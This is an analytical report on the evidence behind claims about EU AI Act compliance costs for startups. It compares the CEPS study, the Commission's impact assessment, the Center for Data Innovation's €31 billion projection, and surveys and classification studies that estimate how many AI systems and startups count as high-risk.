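# The evidence behind startup warnings about EU AI Act compliance costs

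## What the Act asks of startups and how the Commission estimated the cost

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices and allows high-risk systems only if they meet strict requirements. Some other systems have lighter transparency obligations, such as telling people they are dealing with AI or labelling synthetic content. Most of the rest face few specific rules.

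A system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex I covers AI that serves as a safety part of a regulated product, such as a toy or a medical device. Annex III lists sensitive uses, among them hiring and the detection of exam fraud. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, defers the high-risk duties and narrows what counts as a safety part, excluding AI that only adds convenience or improves performance.

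The Act places most duties on the provider, the company that builds a system and puts it on the market, and fewer on the deployer, which uses it. A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the training data, write technical documentation, keep logs, inform deployers, make human oversight possible and ensure accuracy and robustness. It also needs a quality management system (QMS), meaning documented company-wide procedures for design, testing and monitoring. The system must pass a conformity assessment before sale. Sometimes a notified body, an officially authorised independent organisation, carries out the assessment. For most Annex III uses the provider does it itself, although the Commission may later require outside assessment (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2024).

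The Act gives small firms some relief but does not exempt them. They get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test a product under official supervision. Notified bodies must consider their size when setting fees, and they may meet parts of the quality management system requirement in a simplified way.

The cost of compliance for a startup depends on how much it costs to make one system compliant, what share of systems count as high-risk, and how much of the work companies would do without the law.

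### The cost of one system

Before proposing the law, the Commission ordered an outside cost estimate, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) produced it for CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. The CEPS study's figures are considerably higher than those in the Commission's own, separate impact assessment.

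The final legal text did not exist yet, so the team estimated the cost of five requirements from the Commission's 2020 White Paper. For each requirement, the team listed the tasks a company would have to do, rated them as easy, moderate or complex, and assigned times from standard tables that the German government uses to measure the burden of regulation. For instance, it allotted 1,500 minutes to writing instructions for use and 1,800 to answering queries. The team priced each hour at €32, the EU average for the information and communication sector, and then added the cost of extra staff and purchases.

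| Requirement | Minutes of labour | Labour at €32 an hour | Other costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 5,180.5 | €2,763 | none | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | 2,231 | €1,190 | €3,200 (staff) | €4,390 |
| Information provision | 6,800 | €3,627 | none | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 1,620 | €864 | €6,900 (staff, software) | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 4,750 | €2,533 | €8,200 (staff, security testing) | €10,733 |
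| All five | 20,581.5 | €10,977 | €18,300 | €29,277 |

The labour amounts to 343 hours, about nine weeks of one person's time, and makes up a little more than a third of the total cost. Most of the rest is €12,800 a year for a fifth of a full-time post and €5,000 for security testing. The remaining €500 is listed as software in one of the study's tables and as data in another. The total of €29,277 a year is 17% of €170,000, which the team uses as the development cost of a reference system.

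The €170,000 figure comes from price ranges on AI vendors' websites, which vary widely. At one point the study puts an average customised system at anything from $6,000 to $300,000. Renda and colleagues regard the exact value as secondary because they asked experts to judge compliance cost as a percentage of development cost, so a system worth twice as much counts as two units. This works well enough for estimating the total cost across a market, but it is less helpful for a small company with a cheap product. At the same percentage, a system worth €17,000 would need only about €2,900 of compliance work a year, even though its developers have just as many rules to read.

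The wage of €32 an hour is also doubtful. Most of the experts at one of the team's workshops thought it too low for people who work on AI. The team kept it, arguing that these critics came from richer member states and that the figure had to represent the whole EU. At twice that wage, the same 343 hours would cost about €22,000, and the total would rise to roughly €40,000.

These estimates assume a company that starts from nothing. To account for work that companies do anyway, the team deducted a business-as-usual factor, which it based on an index of how heavily 17 sectors use data rather than on observation of AI companies. It assumed that IT, the most data-intensive sector, could avoid half of the compliance cost and that the others would avoid less, in proportion to their data use. Transport, for example, saves 5.63%. The team also assumed that the other sectors would gradually catch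 up with IT. On those assumptions, the average saving grows from about 9% in 2020 to 36% in 2025, and the yearly cost of the reference system falls to €18,629, or 11% of its value.

Under the model, a startup in the IT sector would get the full 50% reduction and pay about €14,600. But a sector's data intensity is weak evidence that a two-year-old company with six engineers already has half of the required procedures in place.

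There is even less evidence for the share of systems that are high-risk. Renda and colleagues assume 10% and add that nobody knows the true share, which would depend on the legal definition and on how far companies moved their investment away from regulated uses. The assumption affects estimates of the total cost across the market, but not what any one company pays. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, later multiplied the unit cost across the market to reach €31 billion.

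### The quality management system

The €29,277 does not include a quality management system, which would cost a startup without one far more. Renda and colleagues estimated that cost separately and relied largely on one person, Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips. In two long interviews, Cobbaert worked through the case of a company with 100 employees that launches one medical device on the EU market. The team presented the resulting numbers at a workshop, where six of 11 respondents judged them the most realistic.

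In Cobbaert's example, setting up the QMS costs €80,000 to €160,000, and a notified body charges €32,550 to €65,100 to audit it. An information security management system costs €30,000 to set up and €32,550 to audit. Training and QMS paperwork cost smaller amounts. The product needs documentation (€10,000 to €30,000) and a review by the notified body (€3,000 to €7,500). Running costs are €71,400 a year, nearly all of it the salary of one full-time person who keeps the system up to date. In total, the first year costs €264,400 to €401,450.

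To adapt this to smaller companies the team used a simple formula:

total cost = fixed cost + variable cost × staff/100

In the published results, the team counted the annual audit and the full-time post as fixed costs, staff training as a variable cost, and every other item as half fixed and half variable. For a company without a QMS, the fixed part is between €167,100 and €235,625, and the variable part is between €97,300 and €165,825. A company of ten would therefore pay between about €177,000 (€167,100 + €97,300 × 10/100) and about €252,000 (€235,625 + €165,825 × 10/100).

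| Staff | No QMS yet, first year | The same, per head | QMS already in place, first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | €177,000 to €252,000† | €18,000 to €25,000† | €136,000 to €167,000† |
| 50 | €216,000 to €319,000 | €4,300 to €6,400† | €159,000 to €202,000 |
| 100 | €264,400 to €401,450 | €2,600 to €4,000† | €189,150 to €246,200† |

† Own arithmetic from the study's formula and cost items. The other figures are the study's.

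A company with a tenth of the staff still pays about two-thirds as much, so its cost per employee is more than six times as high. This is the study's best support for the startups' complaint, but it depends heavily on how costs are split between fixed and variable. Both the even split and the full-time post are assumptions, and a company of ten would be unlikely to assign one employee to the work full time if it could buy the service by the day.

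The medical device model also fits some startups badly. A company that sells hiring software falls under Annex III and can assess its own product, so it does not need a notified body. Removing every outside audit and review lowers the ten-person company's first-year cost to between €130,000 and €185,000, which is still a very large sum for a company of that size.

The figures are probably too high for companies that already have a QMS. Renda and colleagues write that these companies cannot distinguish the cost of the full-time post (€62,400) from business as usual, but the figures still include it. Without that cost, a company of 50 people would pay about €97,000 to €140,000.

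Other omissions lower the estimate. The team excluded outside legal advice because the need for it varies so much between companies. The companies it consulted disagreed and wanted legal fees counted under each requirement. The rates the team found ran from €250 to €1,600 an hour, so forty hours of advice would cost between €10,000 and €64,000. The team also left out the income a company loses when waiting for a certificate delays its entry to the market, though it describes this as a major opportunity cost.

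Even so, Renda and colleagues thought the law would likely have a moderate effect on the survival of small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) if it covered only high-risk systems. Developers would pass part of the cost on to customers, and companies that merely buy a certified system would not pay for its assessment directly. The team was more worried about newcomers and accepted that the upfront cost of a QMS could be a barrier to entry. Some of the companies it interviewed said they might stay out of regulated uses. SME representatives proposed shared platforms for testing and legal advice, which would spread some of the fixed cost.

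To judge the burden on SMEs, the team compared it with the cost of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, using a figure of €330 to €495 per employee. But the study's own first-year estimate for a company of 100 employees without a QMS is about eight times as much per employee.

### The Commission's lower figures

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) starts from the same five unit costs and arrives at €6,000 to €7,000 per application. It excludes the cost of robustness and accuracy (€10,733) because companies have to make sure their products work anyway, so only those that neglect normal practice would face it. It also excludes human oversight (€7,764), which is mostly a running cost for the deployer. The other three requirements total €10,780, which the Commission rounds to €10,000 and then reduces by about a third for business as usual.

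The argument about robustness is reasonable for ordinary testing. It is weaker for the written explanations, outside security tests and records included in the €10,733, since a startup can ship a working product without them. The Commission may also be deducting the same costs twice. The 36% in the CEPS study is an average across all five requirements, including the ones that companies are most likely to meet already. The Commission removes one of those and still takes a discount of about the same size from the rest. It argues that companies with high-risk products would be more careful than average even without a law, because the public is watching them, but does not quantify this.

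Renda and colleagues present €29,277 as a yearly cost, whereas the European Commission treats its €6,000 to €7,000 as a fixed, one-time cost per application. Deployers would pay a further €5,000 to €8,000 a year for human oversight where the use requires it. A startup that runs its own high-risk system would pay both costs, because it is provider and deployer.

The Commission adds €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, the price of having a notified body review the documentation for one to two and a half days. The review in Cobbaert's example costs the same. The Commission's estimate leaves out most of the other items in that example, above all the cost of setting up a QMS. These omissions account for most of the difference between the Commission's figures and the six-figure sums in the CEPS study.

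The Commission left out the cost of setting up a QMS because it expected the companies concerned to have one already. Companies whose products go through outside assessment need one under existing product law. The Commission presumed that sellers of remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition in public places, also have one, since no customer would risk its reputation on a system without proper quality control. An established maker of medical devices may well have a QMS already. But the reasoning covers only companies that face a third-party assessment, and the Act as adopted requires a QMS from every provider of a high-risk system. A young company that sells software for ranking job applicants faces no such assessment and quite possibly has no QMS, in which case the Commission's total leaves out its largest compliance cost.

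The European Commission's estimate that 5% to 15% of applications would be high-risk reflects what the drafters intended and, like the 10% in the CEPS study, was not measured. The Commission reasoned that the category rested on "exceptional circumstances" and should therefore include no more than that share of applications. At the time, legislators had not yet settled the list of high-risk uses, and nobody had sorted a sample of real products. Surveys that later did so found different shares.

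The Commission itself compared its estimate of €6,000 to €7,000 with the average yearly value added of an SME (€174,000) and of a firm with fewer than ten employees (€69,000). For the smaller firm, meeting the requirements would cost 9% to 10% of a year's value added, excluding the costs of verification and a quality management system.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021), a Commission body that reviews draft impact assessments, gave the first draft of the Act's assessment a negative opinion after a meeting in December 2020. One of the three main shortcomings was that the Board could not tell how large the costs were for the kinds of AI the law would cover, or whether fixed costs might keep SMEs out of the market.

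The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's second opinion, of March 2021, was positive but repeated the objection that the draft did not clearly justify its cost levels or give their sources. The Board asked for a detailed account of where and why those levels differed from the supporting study. It also said that the remaining uncertainty made it hard to judge whether fixed costs would be prohibitive for SMEs and new entrants.

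The final text, dated 21 April 2021, keeps the draft's estimates of €6,000 to €7,000 and €3,000 to €7,500, but it does cite the CEPS study as the source and list the five unit costs, so readers can trace how one set of figures leads to the other. The European Commission first states that the requirements would not create a barrier to entry for SMEs. But a few paragraphs later it concedes that its support measures would not fully offset the costs, and that whether some SMEs stay out of certain high-risk markets will depend on the competition there.

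## The Center for Data Innovation's €31 billion projection and the replies to it

*About the Center* describes the Center for Data Innovation as part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a non-profit think tank in Washington. ITIF set it up to work on data policy (ITIF, 2013), and corporations, charitable foundations and individuals fund it. ITIF's *Our Supporters* page currently lists Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia among those who gave more than $10,000 in the past year. The 2021 donors may have been different, but The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy* (2021) lists employees of Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Facebook among ITIF's board members that July. Companies like these had an interest in a lighter law, so the Center's arithmetic is worth checking, and anyone can check it because most of its inputs come from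 the CEPS study.

In July 2021, three months after the Commission proposed the Act, the Center's analyst Benjamin Mueller claimed in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. In the accompanying press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller added that a small business with a turnover of €10 million would face compliance costs of up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, or about 40% of its profits.

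### Where the €31 billion comes from

To estimate costs for the whole EU, Renda and colleagues took market researchers' forecasts of global AI investment and assigned 22% of it to the EU. They divided the EU's share by €170,000, the value of their reference system, to estimate the number of systems, then multiplied that number by the unit cost of €29,277. They repeated the calculation for two forecasts. EU investment grows from €10.7 billion in 2020 to €66.3 billion in 2025 in the higher forecast, and from €3.5 billion to €31.7 billion in the lower one.

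If the higher forecast is used, every AI system is covered and nothing is deducted for business as usual, the study's yearly costs for 2021 to 2025 are €2.66 billion, €3.83 billion, €5.51 billion, €7.93 billion and €11.41 billion, which add up to €31.3 billion. Mueller evidently used these figures or the percentage behind them. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (CEPS, 2021) quotes his report's projection of "17% of overhead on all AI spending", and 17% of the forecast investment for those five years is €30.9 billion.

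| Cost to the EU, 2021 to 2025 | Higher forecast | Lower forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All AI systems, nothing deducted | €31.3 billion | €13.6 billion |
| All AI systems, business as usual deducted | €24.2 billion | €10.4 billion |
| 35% of systems, nothing deducted† | €11.0 billion | €4.8 billion |
| 10% of systems, nothing deducted† | €3.1 billion | €1.4 billion |
| 10% of systems, business as usual deducted | €2.4 billion | €1.0 billion |
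| The same, plus conformity assessment | €4.4 billion | no estimate |

† Own arithmetic. The other rows add up the study's yearly figures.

Mueller's choice of the higher forecast is defensible, because Renda and colleagues also expected it to be the more accurate of the two. The choice of years is harder to defend, because the sum starts in 2021, when the law was only a proposal, while the study assumed it would take effect in 2022. The high-risk duties ultimately did not apply in any of the five years.

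The claim about investment is hard to reconstruct. The projected fall of "almost 20%" is close to the 17% overhead, and Mueller attributes it to the deterrent effect of compliance costs. But a 17% cost increase does not by itself reduce investment by 17%. A company with a fixed budget would buy about 15% less AI, while others might spend more or abandon AI altogether. The two headline figures also conflict, because if investment fell by a fifth, compliance costs would fall with it, from €31 billion to about €25 billion.

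The press release puts the yearly compliance cost by 2025 at €10.9 billion, but the study's table puts it at €11.4 billion. Tech Monitor, a technology news site, reports the €10.9 billion as the investment lost over the whole period, though a fifth of the forecast investment would be €36 billion.

### What the CEPS study's own total leaves out

The study's tables list costs of €2.4 billion for the requirements and €2.0 billion for conformity assessment under a law that covers only high-risk systems. The total of €4.4 billion is a seventh of Mueller's, but neither figure is a firm estimate.

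The €2.0 billion figure is based on the assumption that a notified body examines every high-risk product. Renda and colleagues put the price at €23,000 per product, or €16,800 if the product already needs an assessment under other laws. They assumed that 70% of products do. The price includes 150 hours of paperwork, which is how long an earlier Commission study found it takes to document a laptop. Most providers of Annex III systems can assess their own products, so they will not pay the notified body's share, which is €18,200 of the €23,000.

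On the other hand, the €4.4 billion excludes the cost of setting up quality management systems (QMS). Renda and colleagues could not estimate that cost for the whole market because they did not know how many companies would choose to set one up. By their formula, a ten-person company without a QMS would pay roughly €0.2 million for one in its first year. Ten thousand such companies would pay about €2 billion, as much as the entire amount for conformity assessment.

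The study also counts the €29,277 only once per system, in the year of the investment, although it describes the cost as annual. If every system built from 2021 on stayed in use and incurred the cost each year, the €2.4 billion would rise to about €5.4 billion.

### How much of AI is high-risk

In its September 2021 reply, CEPS mainly objected that the costly duties apply only to high-risk systems, which its study had put at 10% of all AI systems. A Commission official made the same point to Tech Monitor, saying Mueller had multiplied the percentage by all AI investment instead of by investment in high-risk applications. They were right, and this correction alone reduces the projected cost from €31.3 billion to €3.1 billion.

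Mueller replied that the 10% was arbitrary. This is a fair objection, since the CEPS study itself describes the figure as an assumption. He had added up the value of the sectors he considered high-risk and arrived at 35% of the European economy, about €3.4 trillion of activity. But if 35% of AI investment were high-risk, the cost would be €11 billion, not the €31 billion he projected.

CEPS also objected to counting whole sectors, because the Act regulates particular uses within them. In education, for example, the proposal covered systems that assess students or decide who gets a place, but not a school's timetabling software. Mueller's list also includes IT and scientific and technical services, which are not among the areas in Annex III. It omits most of manufacturing, although a manufacturer that uses AI to rank job applicants is using a high-risk system. A sector's value is therefore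 a poor guide to how much of its AI the law covers, and relying on it can produce estimates that are too high or too low.

Mueller had a better argument about the breadth of the legal definitions. In *More Than Meets The AI*, a second paper for the Center, Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) pointed out that the proposal counted logic-based and statistical methods as AI, so software as simple as a linear regression could qualify. Their examples include an Excel macro that a school uses to check whether applicants live in its catchment area, and a recruitment website that warns applicants who lack a required licence. The proposal would arguably have classed both as high-risk because each serves a purpose on its high-risk list.

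Some of their other examples are less convincing. One is a tool that helps a bank's call-centre staff find customer files, included because it relates to access to financial services. Another is a chatbot that guides citizens around a government website. Neither tool is used to decide who gets a loan or a benefit, so counting them as high-risk repeats the mistake of treating a whole area as regulated.

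A broad definition could raise the total cost even if the high-risk share stayed at 10%, because that share would apply to much more software. But the cost model cannot measure this effect, since a percentage of development cost is almost nothing for a cheap macro. Legislators later dropped the list of techniques, and the recitals of the adopted Act exclude software that only executes rules written by people, which rules out the Excel macro and probably the licence check.

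Barczentewicz and Mueller also note that companies outside the high-risk category still have to study the law to find out that they are outside it, and watch for changes to the list. This is probably a small cost for a startup, but neither they nor CEPS estimate it.

### What companies would do anyway

CEPS's second objection, also correct, was that the full 17% applies only to a company that does not already meet any of the requirements. This matters much less than the objection about coverage. Deducting what companies would spend on these measures without the Act lowers the high-risk total from €3.1 billion to €2.4 billion.

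Part of that deduction is questionable. Renda and colleagues raised it from 9% to 36% over five years, partly because they expected companies to become familiar with their obligations once the law was in place. But companies that learn to do this work because of the law would not have done it otherwise. If the deduction stayed at 9%, the requirements would cost €2.8 billion.

The Commission official repeated to Tech Monitor the impact assessment's argument that products have to be robust and accurate anyway in order to work. Mueller answered that, if this were true, "surely that undermines the need for the law in the first place". The official replied that safety and fundamental rights could not depend on the good will of companies. These positions can both hold if most companies test their products properly and some do not. The law would then cost careful companies little and careless ones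 a lot. But Mueller has a point about the limits of the Commission's argument, since duties that nearly every company already fulfils cannot bring large benefits.

He made a similar point about quality management systems. Commission staff told Khari Johnson, in his *Wired* article *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’*, that including the cost of these systems in the impact assessment would have been "misleading". In the passage, which ITIF republished, Mueller says that his own figure does include that cost. Barczentewicz and Mueller argue that when the Commission presumed companies already have such a system, it was thinking of established companies, whereas a new technology ought to produce new ones. This is the Center's strongest argument about startups, and it is consistent with the CEPS study's own concern about newcomers. Barczentewicz and Mueller go too far, however, when they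 write that the study considered only existing businesses, since they quote its warning about new entrants.

### The €400,000 and the 40%

CEPS had a weaker case when it said that Mueller's €400,000 differed from its own numbers. Its study gives a first-year total of €264,400 to €401,450 for a company of 100 people without a QMS. That range combines €193,000 to €330,000 for setting up the QMS with €71,400 a year for maintaining it. CEPS suspected that Mueller had added the maintenance figure to the upper setup figure. He may well have, but the CEPS study adds the same costs to reach its own total.

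The problem is that Mueller presented the number as the cost for a small business, which Tech Monitor describes as one with up to 50 employees or €10 million in turnover. The Commission official objected that the estimate came from the medical device sector and was the maximum for a company of 100 starting from scratch. The study's estimate for a company of 50 is €216,000 to €319,000. The press release also refers to a business that "deploys" a high-risk system, but, as CEPS pointed out, the QMS requirement applies to providers.

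The 40% figure assumes a profit margin of 10%. A company with a turnover of €10 million would then make a profit of €1 million, and compliance costs of €400,000 would take 40% of it. With the study's figures for a company of 50 people, the costs would take between 22% and 32% of that profit in the first year. After that, the running costs of €71,400 would take about 7%.

Mueller's example exaggerates the cost for the company he describes, but it understates the problem for smaller companies, whose burden could be far worse than 40%. A company with ten employees, a turnover of €2 million and the same margin makes a profit of €200,000 a year, and the study's formula gives it a first-year cost of €177,000 to €252,000. Many startups make no profit and would have to pay out of their investors' money.

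The official called the €400,000 case "truly exceptional". Mueller replied that the Commission should then offer to reimburse any company that had to pay for a QMS. The official pointed to the support measures in the Commission's Coordinated Plan on AI but made no such offer.

### Estimates for a single company

Two analyses from outside the dispute looked at individual companies. In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (August 2021), Meeri Haataja, who runs the Finnish company Saidot, and Joanna Bryson, a professor at the Hertie School in Berlin, examined the Commission's figures and commented on the Center's. They stress that the impact assessment and the CEPS study are separate sources, since the Commission left out some of the study's cost categories. Mueller had missed this and attributed the CEPS figures to the Commission's impact assessment, which made it look as if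 the Commission itself had calculated a cost of €400,000. CEPS complained that his page references did not exist in the impact assessment. Haataja and Bryson also listed topics on which the Commission should explain its costs further.

In 2022 a team at the consultancy Intellera tested the CEPS method on a model company with 150 employees, 50 of them developers, and revenues of €23.2 million. Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues, in *The AI Act*, calculated its costs in several ways:

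| Method | Total cost | Share of revenue | Full-time staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the market value of its AI | €3,977,779 | 17.3% | 70.6 |
| In proportion to its research and development | €610,947 | 2.7% | 10.8 |
| From the software and work actually needed | €301,200 | 1.3% | 2.75 |
| The same, with help from EU innovation hubs and test facilities | €229,444 | 1.0% | 2.02 |

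The first result is absurd, because nearly half of the company's staff would be working on compliance. The error comes from applying a percentage of development cost to sales, which also have to pay for marketing, support and profit. Like Mueller, Renda and colleagues based their EU-wide totals on forecasts of the AI market, so the €4.4 billion may be too high for the same reason.

Pellegrino and colleagues prefer the estimate of €301,200, which would be 13% of the model company's profit at a 10% margin. This estimate comes from a model, and they ask for research to check it against real companies. The model company is also much larger than a typical startup, so the result is of little use for judging the effect on a team of ten.

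### How the figures spread

The English-language press reported the €31 billion as $36 billion. *Europe's Proposed A.I. Law Could Cost Its Economy $36 Billion* (2021), a news story that ITIF reposted, appeared the day after the report, and the trade site PYMNTS followed with *EU's AI Law Will Have 'Chilling' $36B Impact, Study Says*. The Next Web attacked the report as "fuzzy, cherry-picked math" but repeated its main figures without correcting them. When CEPS replied two months later, it cited the headlines in explaining why.

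Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, used the figures for small companies in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, in which he asked the committees in charge of the law to order a substitute assessment. He repeated the 35%, the €400,000 and the 40% without mentioning the Center. In his request, Mueller's "up to €400,000" appears as "at least €400,000", and a first-year total that includes product documentation and running costs appears as the one-off price of a QMS.

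Voss also assumed that the average European SME has a turnover of €10 million. The Commission's impact assessment puts the average SME's value added at €174,000 a year, so a company with €1 million in profit is far above the average. Some of his other questions were fair, such as why the Commission had used a wage of €32 an hour and whether the estimate should include outside legal advice.

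## How many startups build high-risk systems: surveys and classification studies

Mueller's 35% came from adding up economic sectors. Between 2022 and 2026, four studies looked at actual products. They put the high-risk share at 18% to 33%, above the 5% to 15% the Commission had assumed, but they counted different things. Three of the four come from appliedAI, a Munich initiative that promotes AI use in European companies, or from its non-profit subsidiary. Till Klein, who leads the group's work on AI regulation, is an author of all three.

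### The survey of December 2022

Liebl and Klein (2022) surveyed 113 startups and other AI developers in Austria, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden, along with 15 venture capital firms, for *AI Act Impact Survey*. National AI associations helped distribute the survey, according to appliedAI's slides on it. Founders worried about the Act were probably more likely to respond. Liebl and Klein cite an estimate of 1,600 AI startups in Europe in 2019, so the sample may cover about 7% of them.

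The startups had to place their main product in one of the risk classes of the law, which was still under negotiation. About 33% chose high-risk. The survey's headline range of "33% to 50%" also includes startups that were unsure. ActuIA, a French AI news site, reports that 15% were unsure, which brings the total to 48%. That total is an upper limit because it counts every unsure startup as high-risk.

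Liebl and Klein concede that they do not know how well respondents understood the Act. About a third had not studied it before the survey. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) write in *Self-Service or Not?* that the Act's classification scheme is complex and that applying it takes legal, technical and domain expertise. Few small startups have all three kinds of expertise in-house.

In the survey, 51% expected the Act to slow their development work and about 16% expected a positive effect. The share considering giving up AI development or relocating outside the EU is 16% in the survey's summary but about 12% in the body of the report. Companies could give more than one answer, and the 113 companies gave 142 in total. Eighteen answers would be just under 13% of the 142 but 16% of the companies, so both percentages may describe the same replies. If the 51% is also a share of answers, it represents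 about 72 replies, which means nearly two-thirds of the companies expected a slowdown.

The answer options were also flawed. Liebl and Klein defined "neutral impact" as costs that outweigh the benefits, so a company that expected costs and benefits to balance had no suitable option.

### The cost question and the investors

The survey's cost figures are its weakest part. Companies could enter any estimate, and 63 gave one. Half estimated between €160,000 and €330,000, and about 20% estimated more. ActuIA reports that 9.5%, or six companies, expected more than €500,000. The slides present these answers as confirmation of the official estimate.

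But just before asking respondents for their own estimates, the questionnaire showed them the CEPS figures of €193,000 to €330,050 for a company without a QMS and €159,000 to €202,000 for a company with one. Together, these ranges run from €159,000 to €330,050, almost exactly the band that contains half of the answers. Many founders had probably never priced a QMS and relied on the figures they had just read.

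The questionnaire also applied one of those ranges, €193,000 to €330,050, to an enterprise of 50 employees, but in the CEPS study that range is for a company of 100.

A heading in the report also says that half the startups do not know how to afford these costs, but no survey question covered this. The closest evidence is that 76 startups wanted additional funding. One French startup replied that it could not estimate the cost because it had four people and no one responsible for quality.

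The investor results come from very few firms. Liebl and Klein report that 73% of the venture capital firms, or about eleven, expected the Act to make European AI startups less competitive. Before answering, the firms read that about 38% of startups had said they would be high-risk and that another 17% might be. Both percentages are higher than the published ones, perhaps because the startup survey was still running when the investor survey began.

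Liebl and Klein also asked investors whether they were considering moving their money. ActuIA's percentages correspond to about eight answers for European startups that do not use AI, seven for AI startups outside Europe and three for AI startups in Europe. The form had no option for keeping investments unchanged, so investors who weren't considering a move had to choose "other" or skip the question.

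The one company that the survey describes in detail was developing a medical device to warn intensive-care staff of rising brain pressure. The company put the cost of certification by a notified body at €300,000 to €400,000 and the wait at around 12 months. Those costs arise under existing medical device law, not the AI Act. The company could not estimate what the Act would add, but the uncertainty was already affecting its plans, and it was seriously considering switching from high-risk work to software for the creative arts.

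### How Allied for Startups used the results

Allied for Startups, a network of startup associations, publicised the survey in a summary, *Exploring the impact of the AI Act on Startups in Europe survey*. The summary says that about 33% to 50% of the startups would classify their systems as high-risk, but doesn't explain that the upper end includes those that were unsure. It repeats the 73% and the 16%, but omits the 12% and the startups that expected to benefit. It also predicts, without any support from the survey, that investment will fall and that job creation by AI startups "will come to a halt".

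Allied for Startups points out that the Act applies to any system sold in the EU, wherever the provider is based. A startup that moved abroad but kept its European customers would therefore still have to comply.

The network also passed on appliedAI's recommendation to narrow the high-risk criteria until the share came closer to 5% to 15%. This treats the Commission's forecast as a target, but a higher share than expected shows only that the forecast was wrong, not that the additional systems are harmless. ActuIA reports that members of the European Parliament also received the survey data.

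### Two classifications of real systems

The appliedAI study *AI Act* (March 2023) classified 106 AI systems from a public library of examples, covering ten company functions such as purchasing, marketing and human resources. It rated 19 systems (18%) as high-risk, 44 (42%) as low-risk and one as possibly prohibited. The remaining 42 (40%) were unclear, so the high-risk share could be from 18% to 58%. The study rated nine of the ten human resources systems as high-risk, but none of the 14 for marketing and sales.

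Many of the unclear cases arose because the drafts left terms undefined. For instance, the drafts counted systems that allocate tasks to workers as high-risk. A system that suggests routes to truck drivers might count if the employer expects them to follow the suggestions, but probably not if they are free to ignore them.

When appliedAI discussed its results with the EU institutions, it learned that most of the unclear cases could turn out to be low-risk. It nevertheless assumed that companies in doubt would tend to treat a system as high-risk. Both may be right, in which case more companies would pay for compliance than legally have to.

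The sample left out AI made for particular industries, such as medicine and aviation. Those products feature heavily in the work of Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*. They started with 760 entries from a public database of German AI projects, to which any company or person could add a description. After removing duplicates and entries that were too vague, two computer scientists and a legal scholar independently classified the rest under the April 2021 proposal. They agreed on a final class for 514 projects:

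| Class | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 160 | 31% |
| Transparency obligations only | 39 | 8% |
| Low-risk | 315 | 61% |

Medical devices account for 98 of the 160 high-risk projects. Without them, the high-risk share would be 15%, the top of the Commission's range. Only 25 projects, or 5% of the full sample, were high-risk because of a sensitive use listed in Annex III. Medical device makers usually need a QMS anyway, so the CEPS study's highest cost estimates probably apply to few of the high-risk projects.

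The three reviewers gave the same answer without discussion in 60.5% of cases, compared with the 26% expected by chance. This is a respectable result for short descriptions written for another purpose, but specialists working through hundreds of cases still had to discuss four in ten of them. They never settled 21 others, including a hearing aid that uses AI to reduce noise, where they could not tell whether noise reduction was a safety function. The founders in the 2022 survey classified their own products while filling in a form, and are unlikely to have been more accurate.

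Hauer and colleagues take the large share of low-risk systems as a sign that there is no need to fear over-regulation. They also warn that their percentages should be treated with great caution, because the entries were self-selected and the database is not representative. Their data are from 2019, before the generative AI boom.

*Risk Classification Database* (appliedAI Institute for Europe, 2024) later combined both samples into a set of 641 systems. Almost three in ten are high-risk, and about one in ten is unclear. Combining the samples does not make them more representative.

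### The 2026 study of German startups

*Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, is the largest of the four studies and the only one based on the adopted Act. The Bavarian digital ministry funded the study, which covers 628 startups from the Institute's own 2024 directory. Startups can apply to join the directory or be nominated, and most nominations come from venture capital firms and tech companies. All 628 have at least two full-time staff and make significant use of AI.

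The Institute first used an OpenAI model with web search to collect 2,451 uses of AI from the startups' public descriptions, mainly on their websites. Five language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and Mistral, then classified each use. Each use received the class with the most votes, or the lower-risk class in a tie. Two reviewers checked the classifications and changed those they thought wrong. Each startup then received the class of its riskiest use.

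Of the 559 startups that the Institute could classify, 142 (25.4%) were high-risk, 147 (26.3%) had transparency obligations and 270 (48.3%) were low-risk. None had a prohibited product. The Institute could not classify the other 69, often because the risk level depended on how customers used the product. For example, software that analyses batteries could be high-risk if it performs a safety function in critical infrastructure. The high-risk share of all 628 startups is therefore between 23%, if none of the 69 are high-risk, and 34%, if all of them are.

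Human review greatly reduced the number of startups rated high-risk. The models alone had rated 197 of the 559 startups (35%) as high-risk. Reviewers moved 55 of these to a lower class and moved none up into the high-risk class. The models may have caught every high-risk startup, or reviewers may have looked less closely at products already labelled low-risk. The descriptions are another source of error, because companies write their websites to attract customers and may leave out details that determine the legal class.

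Among 111 startups that build generative AI, 14 (12.6%) built high-risk systems and 66 (59.5%) had transparency obligations. The appliedAI Institute for Europe reports that the number of generative AI startups in Germany grew by 130% over 2024. If the newer startups resemble those in the sample, the high-risk share among all startups could fall, while more startups would face the lighter transparency duties.

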